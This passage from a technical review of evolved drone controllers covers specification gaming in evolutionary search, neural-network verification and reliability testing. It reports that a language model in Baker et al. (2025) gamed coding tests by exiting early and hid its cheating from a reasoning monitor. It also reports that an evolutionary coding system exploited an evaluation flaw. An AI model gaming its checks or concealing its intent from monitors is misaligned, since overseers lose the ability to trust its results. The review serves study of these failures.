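where Δt is the time step and ω is the frequency in radians per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once every six seconds (ω = 1) gains about 1% in energy per second. One that swings ten times as fast multiplies its energy by 2.7 every second. As Lehman and colleagues report, some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumping creatures profited from another bug: when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air.

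Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the time step was calculated.

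### Loopholes in the score

A scoring rule can reward unintended behavior even when the simulated physics is correct. Sims scored his land creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movements, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A taller body travels farther as it falls, so selection favored height, and some creatures also somersaulted. Sims then let each creature settle before scoring began.

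Peter Krcah had to close such a loophole twice when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that the centre of gravity reached. Most successful creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were motionless towers. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times as well without jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

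Programs that repair software have exploited similar loopholes in the tests people write for them. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it to repair a sorting program, they tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the right answers, which were stored in files. One candidate deleted those files, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

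Sometimes the score omits a requirement that experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier search, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Patterns in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. They randomly changed which objects were which every generation, so that evolution could not hard-wire the answers. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input.

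The objects always came in the order food, poison, food, poison. A network could get every answer right without examining the object, by doing the opposite of what had last been correct. The researchers shuffled the order, which made this rule right only half the time, and the problem disappeared.

Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed flat for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they were not deleted.

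Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Mutants survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

This case matters for safety tests used to screen evolved drone controllers. If a test decides which candidates reproduce, it becomes part of the score, and the search can exploit it like any other part. A test that the search never uses does not have this problem.

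Evolution can also exploit test conditions when it runs on real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. It worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson and Paul Layzell later varied the conditions during evolution and, according to Feldt, got circuits that tolerated changes in temperature. Similarly, a controller for the tethered drones at CSIRO could score points by pulling against its tether.

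### Why selection finds flaws

An evolutionary search knows only the score. In a simulator, that score can be written as

score = true quality + simulator error

where the error is positive if the simulator flatters the candidate. Selecting high scores selects for both terms.

In an idealised case, n candidates are all equally good, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The best score is then simply the largest error. The probability that all n errors lie below zσ is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that one of them does. The average of the largest error follows from this:

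E = σ · ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of z. For 100 candidates E is about 2.5σ, and for 40,000 it is about 4.2σ. The Delft landing search would produce 40,000 offspring in one run if it made 100 in each of its 400 generations.

Extra flights reduced the errors in the earlier example of lucky touchdown speeds, but they do not remove errors caused by the simulator. If a controller benefits from badly simulated motors, it will benefit again on each of 250 further flights in the same simulator.

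Real candidates also differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and is independent of the error, the part of a candidate's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + σ²)

Suppose σ is 3 points. Early in a search, when s might be 10, about 92% of a lead is real. Once the candidates become similar and s falls to 1, only 10% is real. This fits Ligot and Birattari's finding that a simulator could barely rank finished robot controllers.

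The model also omits inheritance, which has two opposing effects on the inflation in real searches. Children resemble their parents, so 40,000 candidates contain far fewer than 40,000 independent errors, and the inflation should be smaller than 4.2σ. But inheritance also lets errors accumulate. Suppose one parent has 100 equally good children, whose errors differ from the parent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1σ. The best-scoring child gains 0.25σ of inflation on average. If it becomes the next parent and the process repeats, the total gain passes 4.2σ after 17 generations.

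Real errors in a score are not normally distributed, because a bug can change the score by any amount. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolution strategy that found an unknown bug in the Atari game Q*bert and used it to score nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000.

The size of the search matters most for such rare, large errors. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug, an engineer who tries 50 controllers has a 0.5% chance of seeing it. A search through 40,000 independent candidates has a 98% chance, and selection then copies any candidate that triggers it. If the number of copies doubles each generation, one controller can fill a population of 1,000 in ten generations. An evolutionary search may therefore expose a bug on its first day that engineers had not seen in years of using the same simulator.

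### The same failure in other training methods

The same argument applies to methods that don't use mutation. Any method that searches hard for a high score will tend to find errors in the score, as happened with SkyDreamer's on-off motor commands.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes how a language model that OpenAI was training by reinforcement learning to write code exploited its scoring rule. The model earned its reward by passing tests, and it learned to end the program before all the tests had run and to skip the tests by raising an error. The researchers could detect this by reading the model's written reasoning, which often included the plan to cheat. When they also penalised such reasoning during training, the model eventually continued to cheat, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. Ofria's mutants similarly evolved to evade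 detection once his test affected their survival.

Evolutionary search with language models has the same weakness. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, in which language models write and revise short programs for graphics processors and an evolutionary process keeps the fastest. The company reported that some of these programs were 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct answers. Language models make far better changes than random mutation does, but this system exploited the same type of loophole that GenProg had years earlier.

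### What 32 anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Two of their four categories cover exploits of faulty scores and software bugs. The other two cover parallels with biology and valid solutions that surprised the researchers. For example, Antoine Cully and colleagues asked for the fastest gait in which a six-legged robot's feet never touch the ground. They expected no such gait to exist, but the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

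The collection shows that exploits happen in many kinds of software and to experienced people, but not how often, because nobody counted the searches that went well. The editors accepted 32 of 90 submissions, which doesn't measure how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers, which would supply a denominator for estimating the rate but would still rely on memory.

The bias could make exploits look more or less common than they are. People remember and submit spectacular failures, which inflates the apparent frequency. But Lehman notes that researchers usually fix an exploit before the final experiment and leave it out of the paper. Small exploits may also go unnoticed, since a score that is 5% too high looks like a good result. The discrepancies in Feldt's case are a reason to be cautious about details, even in a collection that its editors describe as fact-checked.

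### The tank detector and the drone that attacked its operator

Two stories about machines that learned the wrong thing are more famous than any of these cases but have much weaker evidence.

In the usual version of an often-repeated story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. Gwern searched for the source in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found dozens of retellings that disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and even which pictures were the sunny ones. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without calling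 it one.

There was a real project in the background. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group also knew about the brightness problem. An early report describes a filter that compares each point with its neighbours. In one dimension, such a filter doubles the middle value and subtracts the values on either side. The row 10, 50, 10 and the brighter row 30, 70, 30 both give 80, because overall brightness has no effect.

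The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a talk on a network that detected tanks, he had suggested that it was only distinguishing a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone had tested this. Gwern thinks that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people later repeated Fredkin's suggestion as fact. This is plausible, but the link between the talk and Kanal's project is a guess.

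The general problem is real, and there is better evidence for it than the tank story. In one study that Gwern cites, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark in the pictures. In another, a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on a different collection of photographs. That is a serious loss, but not the complete failure described in the tank story.

The drone story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023. The society's report of the talk, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog before the correction, described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites and a human gave the final permission. According to the report, the drone attacked the operator who was refusing permission because training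 had rewarded it for destroying the sites.

No such test took place. An Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that the service had not run any such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military, according to an update to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the viral version to the society's report, which carried a correction from the same day.

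The only record of Hamilton's scenario is a talk, a summary and a retraction. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and its logic resembles the documented loopholes, because the imagined score rewards destroyed sites and ignores how the drone gets permission. But a thought experiment shows only what its author expects, so it should not be listed as a case alongside Feldt's.

### Five safety problems, applied to evolution

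Lehman sorts the ways an evolved system can cause accidents into five problems, taken from a framework that Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed for machine learning in general. His running example is an evolved robot that cleans offices. The right-hand column applies each problem to a drone.

| Problem | Cleaning robot | Drone controller |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Reaches its destination but knocks over a vase | Reaches the waypoint but burns out its motors |
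| Reward hacking | Makes new messes in order to clean them up | Cuts its motors to shorten a hovering trial |
| Scalable oversight | Hides dirt under a rug because the human judge only glances at the room | Flies well in a cheap simulator because real test flights cost too much |
| Safe exploration | Has to break a vase to learn that this is bad | Crashes during a search on the real aircraft |
| Distributional shift | Meets an office unlike those in training | Meets stronger wind than any in training |

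Dividing the problems this way is useful because they need different remedies. A perfect scoring rule would prevent reward hacking and penalise breaking a vase, but the robot could still break one while learning. Lehman points out that a random mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe.

Simulator bugs fit the scheme less well. Feldt's score correctly penalised large forces, but the program that calculated those forces was faulty. Changing the penalties would not have fixed the problem, though it can still be called reward hacking.

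Lehman observes that researchers usually avoid these problems by building very bare worlds. A typical simulated robot moves among walls and targets, with nothing fragile to break and nobody to hurt. Controllers cause no damage in such a world because they have no opportunity to. Likewise, the imaginary drone could have attacked its operator in a simulation only if somebody had included an operator.

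### Repairs and where they stop working

The usual repair is to find the exploit, close the loophole and run the search again. This worked for Sims, Cheney and the GenProg researchers. But it closes only the loophole that someone has found, and the next search may find another, as Krcah's did. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

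That approach is tolerable in a simulator, where each failure only wastes time. A failure on a real aircraft can destroy it, so the loopholes have to be closed before it flies.

A simulator can automatically reject any flight that contains a not-a-number value or a force beyond what the machinery could produce, which would have stopped Feldt's programs under either account. It can also compare the energy a vehicle gains with the energy its motors supplied, which would probably have exposed Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots. Neither check would have caught the falling towers, which obeyed the laws of physics, or the networks that relied on food and poison alternating.

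Another option, which Lehman mentions, is to use algorithms that aim for a good enough score instead of the highest possible one. In the idealised model, picking at random among all candidates that score at least one standard deviation above average inflates the score by about 1.5σ, whether the search tested 100 candidates or 40,000. However, a search that stops early may also miss real improvements. If an exploit has already spread through the population, a random choice among the good scores will probably select it.

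Human judgement could replace part of the score, and Lehman sees a role for it in nearly all of the five problems. Watching 40,000 candidates for ten seconds each takes 111 hours, though, and people get tired and bored long before that. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict human judgements, but a search can exploit errors in these models too.

Looking at the winners takes much less effort, and Lehman and colleagues recommend doing so regularly. Krcah discovered his somersaulting poles this way, after their scores had made him suspicious. Looking works best when the exploit is visibly absurd. The Delft network switched its thrust between two extremes, but the simulated drone's landing looked mostly gentle, so an observer would have had to examine the motor commands to notice anything odd.

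## What can be proved about a neural flight controller

A proof can cover flights that nobody has simulated or watched. It needs a requirement, a model of the vehicle, a set of starting states and the network's weights. In the hovering example from the first section, the requirement is a minimum height, the starting states are close to the target, and the model is a set of equations for how the drone moves in the permitted winds. A successful proof shows that the modelled drone never drops below the minimum height, whichever permitted start and winds it is given.

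### The network alone and the whole control cycle

Many published proofs cover one pass through the network and leave out the vehicle. They show that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural version has 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs that describe the encounter and five output scores, one for each possible turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements on these networks. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value when the intruder is distant and much slower.

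Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of 13 tools settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The requirement held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to follow the whole control cycle, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft responds to each advisory. A successful check of the network alone therefore does not guarantee separation, and a failed one does not mean a collision, because the next advisory may correct a bad one.

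*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes another annual competition that tests this. One of its cases is VerticalCAS, a related system of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the requirement holds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet a second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, it holds only at 19.5. Safety at 22.5 feet a second therefore depends on how the pilot responds, which no study of the networks alone could reveal.

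### Computing with ranges

The simplest way to cover every input is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. An interval method calculates such ranges layer by layer through the network. The true output always lies inside the final range, and the calculation takes little longer than running the network on a single input.

Unfortunately, the final range is often much too wide. Write relu(x) for the PX4 network's function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two units both compute relu(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other:

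y = relu(x) − relu(x)

The two units always have the same value, so y is always 0. The interval method loses this information because it keeps only a separate range for each unit. For x between 0 and 1, both ranges are 0 to 1. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the method gives y a range of −1 to 1. It therefore can't prove that y stays below 0.5, even though this is true.

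Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds on y. If the range of x, from 0 to 1, is cut in half, the bounds shrink to ±0.5, and with 100 equal pieces they shrink to ±0.01. However, for a network with five inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces gives ten billion combinations to check.

Better methods carry a formula along with the range. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is simply x, so y = x − x = 0 and the error disappears. If x can also be negative, no single straight line fits. For x between −1 and 1, one can write

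relu(x) = x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4

Subtracting cancels the x/2 and 1/4 terms but not the two error terms, because the method treats the errors as independent. The resulting range is −0.5 to 0.5, half as wide as the interval method's. The best tools in the 2026 competition used refined versions of this idea.

### Splitting into cases

The remaining error comes from units that could be either on or off, and treating the two cases separately removes it. For negative x both units output 0, for positive x both output x, and y is 0 either way. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check.

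The drawback is that the number of possible patterns can double with each undecided unit. Twenty undecided units allow up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. The PX4 network of Hegre and colleagues has 96 hidden units, which allow up to about 8 × 10²⁸ patterns if all are undecided.

A verification tool usually has to check far fewer than the 2^20 on/off patterns of a network with 20 units. If the bounds show that 12 of the units never switch within the input range, only 256 patterns remain. Many patterns are also impossible. In a network with two inputs and a single layer of 20 units, each unit switches along one straight line in the plane of inputs, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. Tools also compute bounds before splitting the problem into cases. They split on an undecided unit or an input only if the bounds are too loose, and drop each case once its bounds are tight enough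 to prove the property.

In general, though, deciding whether any input breaks the requirement is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. This puts it in a large family of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. A set of problems in the verification competition turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, with one input for each variable and hidden units for the clauses. An input that breaks the requirement is a solution to the formula.

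The result implies that no known method verifies every network quickly. A particular controller may still be easy to verify, and each added unit need not double the time. Four tools settled all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million weights, although each question covered only changes to the pixels of a particular picture.

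Verification tools can also give wrong answers. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled and gave no incorrect answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is part of the difficulty. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

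### Why errors grow during a flight

A flight consists of many passes through the network, and the loose bounds from one pass become the starting range for the next. Suppose a drone starts within 1 metre of its target, at distance x, and at each step the controller moves it back by half the distance:

u = −x/2, new x = x + u

After one step the drone is within 0.5 metres, and after ten steps within a millimetre. An interval method bounds x and u separately, with x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step, even though the controller works perfectly. It reaches ±58 metres after ten steps and ±640 million metres after 50.

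As in the subtraction example, this happens because the method ignores that u depends on x. A method that carries formulas would get this example exactly right, but a real drone's motion involves sines, products and a neural network, so even that method would introduce some error at every step.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021) reported in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the fast methods gave bounds too loose to prove anything useful, while the tighter ones were too slow to run during flight. Their own method, which also splits the set of starting states, removed about nine tenths of the excess in the bounds in half the computing time.

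### Reachability analysis of a quadrotor

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could enter. For a controller that updates its command ten times a second, it works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's commands for every state in that set, preferably as formulas in the state.
3. Compute an enclosure of every state the vehicle could pass through in the next tenth of a second while it holds the command.
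4. Compare the enclosure with the requirement, then use the set of states at the end of the interval as the new starting set.

If the enclosures meet the requirement throughout, the proof is complete. If they don't, the controller may still be safe, because the enclosures also contain states that the vehicle never enters. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a tool for this kind of analysis, therefore has a separate result for enclosures that are too large to prove or disprove the requirement. To disprove a requirement, a tool has to find an actual flight that breaks it.

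Early quadrotor examples were small. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) analysed a simplified quadrotor model with six state variables over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the starting positions were limited to a box of 2 by 10 by 5 centimetres. One of the methods used for comparison had not finished after 27 hours.

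The quadrotor in the 2026 competition has 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Along each axis, it starts within 0.4 metres of a reference point and at a speed of up to 0.4 metres a second. Its height has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds, or 50 control steps.

| Tool | Starting set covered | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | All of it | 33 seconds |
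| CROWN-Reach | All of it, in 1,024 pieces | 58 minutes |
| JuliaReach | A box 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions | 10 seconds |

This is a big advance on 2022, but the guarantee holds only if the drone starts perfectly level and without rotation, so a start with a one-degree tilt is outside the proof. The requirement concerns only height, so the drone could still drift sideways. The equations also leave out wind, drag and motor lag.

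Ten commands a second is also slow for a drone. At ArduPilot's 400 updates a second, five seconds would take 2,000 steps. The same competition includes the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, with a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA could prove the requirement only after the starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds looser.

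The networks in this competition have at most a thousand units. Results have hardly changed since 2025, except that one tool runs faster. A network can be much easier to check on its own than together with a vehicle it controls, as the 138-million-weight classifier shows.

### Lyapunov functions

A reachability proof covers only a fixed length of time, while a Lyapunov function can cover a flight of any length. The function, V, assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every control step reduces V, the vehicle can never return to a state with a higher V, and it approaches the target.

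For example, let x be a tilt that doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, and let the motors limit the correction u to between −1 and 1:

new x = 2x + u, where u = −1.5x within the limits

We can use V = x². Up to a tilt of about 0.67, the controller halves the tilt at each step, so V falls to a quarter of its value. At 0.9, the motors are at their limit and the new tilt is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so V still falls, from 0.81 to 0.64. At 1.1, the new tilt is 1.2, so V rises. Calculating a single step is enough to show that V falls for every tilt below 1 in either direction, so the drone recovers from all of them. Such a set of recoverable starts is called a region of attraction.

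Finding V is the hard part, and researchers often train it together with the controller. A verification tool then searches the region for a state in which V does not decrease. Researchers can write the controller, the vehicle's equations and V as one large network, so the tool only has to analyse a single pass through that network to prove a result about flight of any length.

Ladner and colleagues include such a test for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Its network has 275 parameters. The tools had to check whether V falls everywhere in each of 80 regions, with an average time limit of under half a minute per region. Two tools settled all 80, showing that the condition held in 68 and failed in 12. Two other tools found some of the failures but proved the condition in none of the 68 regions where it held.

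The 2026 version of this test models the quadrotor with a small network, which makes the problem easier for the tools. The network was trained to imitate the nonlinear equations used in the corresponding test in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Proofs from the 2026 version apply to those equations only if somebody also bounds the difference between the network and the equations.

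A related method uses a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states the vehicle never leaves. The certificate doesn't have to show that the vehicle reaches a target. The 2026 competition had 12 checks of neural certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and each check covered the entire permitted range of states. Three tools settled all 12. Half of the certificates were invalid, so a trained certificate still has to be checked.

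### Whether evolved controllers are harder to verify

A verification tool receives only a network's weights and connections, so how the network was trained doesn't affect the proof. Evolved controllers can be harder to verify only if evolution tends to produce networks with awkward properties.

NEAT produces networks with irregular wiring, which is mostly an inconvenience for verification. Some of the networks in the verification competition also have an unusual layout, and their designer rewrote them as regular layers with many zero weights so that ordinary tools could handle them. The same can be done with a NEAT network, as long as it has no loops.

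Loops in the network are a bigger problem because they give it a memory. The proof has to cover every remembered number as well as the drone's position and speed. Splitting six state variables into four ranges each makes 4,096 pieces, and splitting four remembered numbers the same way raises the total to over a million. The remembered numbers usually start at known values, so the first steps need no extra splitting, but the uncertainty about them grows during the flight. The closed-loop competition accepts only networks without loops.

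Spiking units add sudden jumps to the controller's output. If a unit fires at a potential of 0.20 and the bounds place its potential between 0.19 and 0.21, it may or may not fire. In the 20-unit Delft landing network, a single output spike moved the thrust command from almost −0.8 g to 0.5 g, so an uncertainty of 0.02 in the potential becomes one of about 1.3 g in the command. An ordinary relu unit would pass on only a small uncertainty. The verification tool would have to treat firing and not firing as separate cases, and split them again at later steps.

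The hardest case is a network whose weights change in flight, like the height controllers of Qiu and colleagues, because every changing weight becomes another state variable. Emami and colleagues describe adaptive aircraft controllers whose learning rules come from a Lyapunov function, which guarantees that the tracking error stays bounded. The basic versions assume that the aircraft can measure its whole state and that the unknown forces depend only on that state, but gusts do not depend on it. A bounded error can also be too large to be safe. An evolved learning rule lacks even this guarantee, because evolution selects rules for their scores, whether or not a proof exists for them.

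Training also has a large effect on how hard a network is to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, that steer a simulated robot past an obstacle. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, one in the usual way and the other on whole sets of states, so that small differences in state would have less effect on its output. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. An evolved network would probably resemble the ordinary one, since a typical fitness function doesn't reward ease of verification, but most reinforcement-learning controllers have the same disadvantage.

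Another test shows that how hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that could be on or off. On a set of 120 problems that included such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all of them but PyRAT settled only 78%, although PyRAT had settled every ACAS Xu check. Unnecessary units left over from an evolutionary search could also make a controller harder to verify.

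Evolved controllers can be tiny. The best Delft landing network has one hidden unit and one output unit. Its memory consists of two potentials, one variable threshold and one trace of recent spikes. These four numbers, together with height, speed and thrust, make seven, plus a few delayed sensor readings. The competition's quadrotor has 12. Hagenaars and colleagues could plot the network's response to its two inputs as a surface and see that it depended mainly on how fast the ground was approaching. However, a 2.9-second landing has about 116 steps of 0.025 seconds, so two spiking units allow up to 2²³² firing sequences. Most of these will be impossible, but a verification tool has to rule them out.

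The claim is therefore plausible for recurrent, spiking and adaptive networks, but weak for an ordinary layered network that was evolved. No direct comparison exists to settle it. Sasaki and colleagues mention only imitation of another controller and reinforcement learning when they describe how the competition's controllers were trained.

Evolution might even have an advantage, because its fitness function doesn't have to be differentiable and so could include the result of a proof, such as the width of the computed set at the end of a flight. At 33 seconds per proof, checking all 320,000 landings in a Delft-sized search would take about four months on one machine, so the search would need to save proofs for its best candidates. The search might also exploit errors in the verification tool, as other searches have exploited errors in simulators, so a different tool should check the winner.

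### Controllers that people can read

Another approach is to evolve something simpler than a network. Scheper and colleagues evolved a behaviour tree that guided the DelFly through a window. The trees averaged about 5,000 nodes at first and grew to 7,000, then shrank below 150 because selection favoured smaller trees, even when they scored slightly worse. The best final tree had 32 nodes, and removing the 24 that had no effect left eight.

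Such a tree issues only three different rudder commands, each under conditions that an engineer can read, so a single decision is easy to check. A proof about the whole flight also needs a model of what the cameras detect and a model of the flapping aircraft, and no accurate model of the aircraft existed.

In simulation, the evolved tree took 40 seconds on average to get through the window, compared with 32 for the hand-designed tree, and passed 15 centimetres from the centre rather than 8. This is little evidence of whether readability makes controllers perform worse, since both controllers were trees and the score rewarded neither speed nor accuracy. The swarm experiments are more informative, since Chocolate's readable controllers sometimes scored below the evolved networks in simulation but did much better on real robots.

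Fuzzy rules are another readable form. A rule might be "if the ground is approaching fast, brake hard". "Fast" is a matter of degree, and the controller blends the commands of all the rules that partly apply. Emami and colleagues note that such rules traditionally depend on expert knowledge, but an evolutionary search can also choose them. They work best with few inputs. With three grades for each input, a full set has nine rules for two inputs but over 14 million for the 15 inputs of the PX4 network. Fewer rules keep the set readable but make the controller's response coarser.

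Evolved programs, like the short ones that steered Barlow's simulated aircraft to a transmitter, have a similar limitation. They are readable only if the search keeps them short, which may mean rejecting longer programs that fly better.

### Errors in the model and the requirement

A proof covers only the equations in the model. In one of the 2026 tests, a network has to bring a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that the network does this if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, modelled the network as reacting continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, so an engineer has to know which assumption matches the real machine.

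A model can allow for some error by including a disturbance of limited size. In the tilt example, suppose a gust can change x by up to 0.1 at every step. The controller is then guaranteed to recover only from tilts below 0.9 instead of 1, and only to within 0.2 of level. This guarantee holds for every sequence of such gusts. But the 0.1 limit has to come from measurements, and the proof no longer applies if a gust exceeds it.

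Disturbance limits are harder to choose for an effect nobody knows about. A proof based on the Delft simulator's simple motor equation might have confirmed soft landings for the 20-unit network, but the real drone would still have landed hard.

The verification tool also cannot detect mistakes in the requirement. The competition's quadrotor could pass its height test while drifting into a wall, because nobody included the wall or limited sideways movement.

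## What testing can show: sample sizes and automated searches for failures

Testing a controller requires only flights, in a simulator or in the air, and a rule for deciding which of them failed. Testers don't need equations of motion or access to the network's weights. If they draw the test conditions at random, they can use the results to put an upper bound on the controller's failure rate. If they search for bad conditions instead, they find more failures but can no longer calculate that bound.

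### How many clean flights are enough

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of its landings, and no landing affects another. The chance that n landings in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually rule out every value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean landings are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, 250 with a rate of up to about 1.2%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the same factor of three for road vehicles.

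These figures are 95% confidence limits, so a tester who applies the rule to many controllers will set the limit too low for at most one in 20. The chance that a particular controller's failure rate is below its limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such controllers usually are.

One crash in 250 landings raises the upper limit on the true crash rate to 1.9%, from 1.2% with no crashes. The most cautious of the Delft racing networks crashed in five of its 43 real flights, or 12%, and its true crash rate could be as high as 23%.

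### A billion hours

Designers of life-critical aircraft systems often aim for about one failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes about three billion flight hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of this problem in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined the obvious ways around it and found that none worked.

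One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already fixed. In one cited example, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those bugs would take hundreds of thousands of years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

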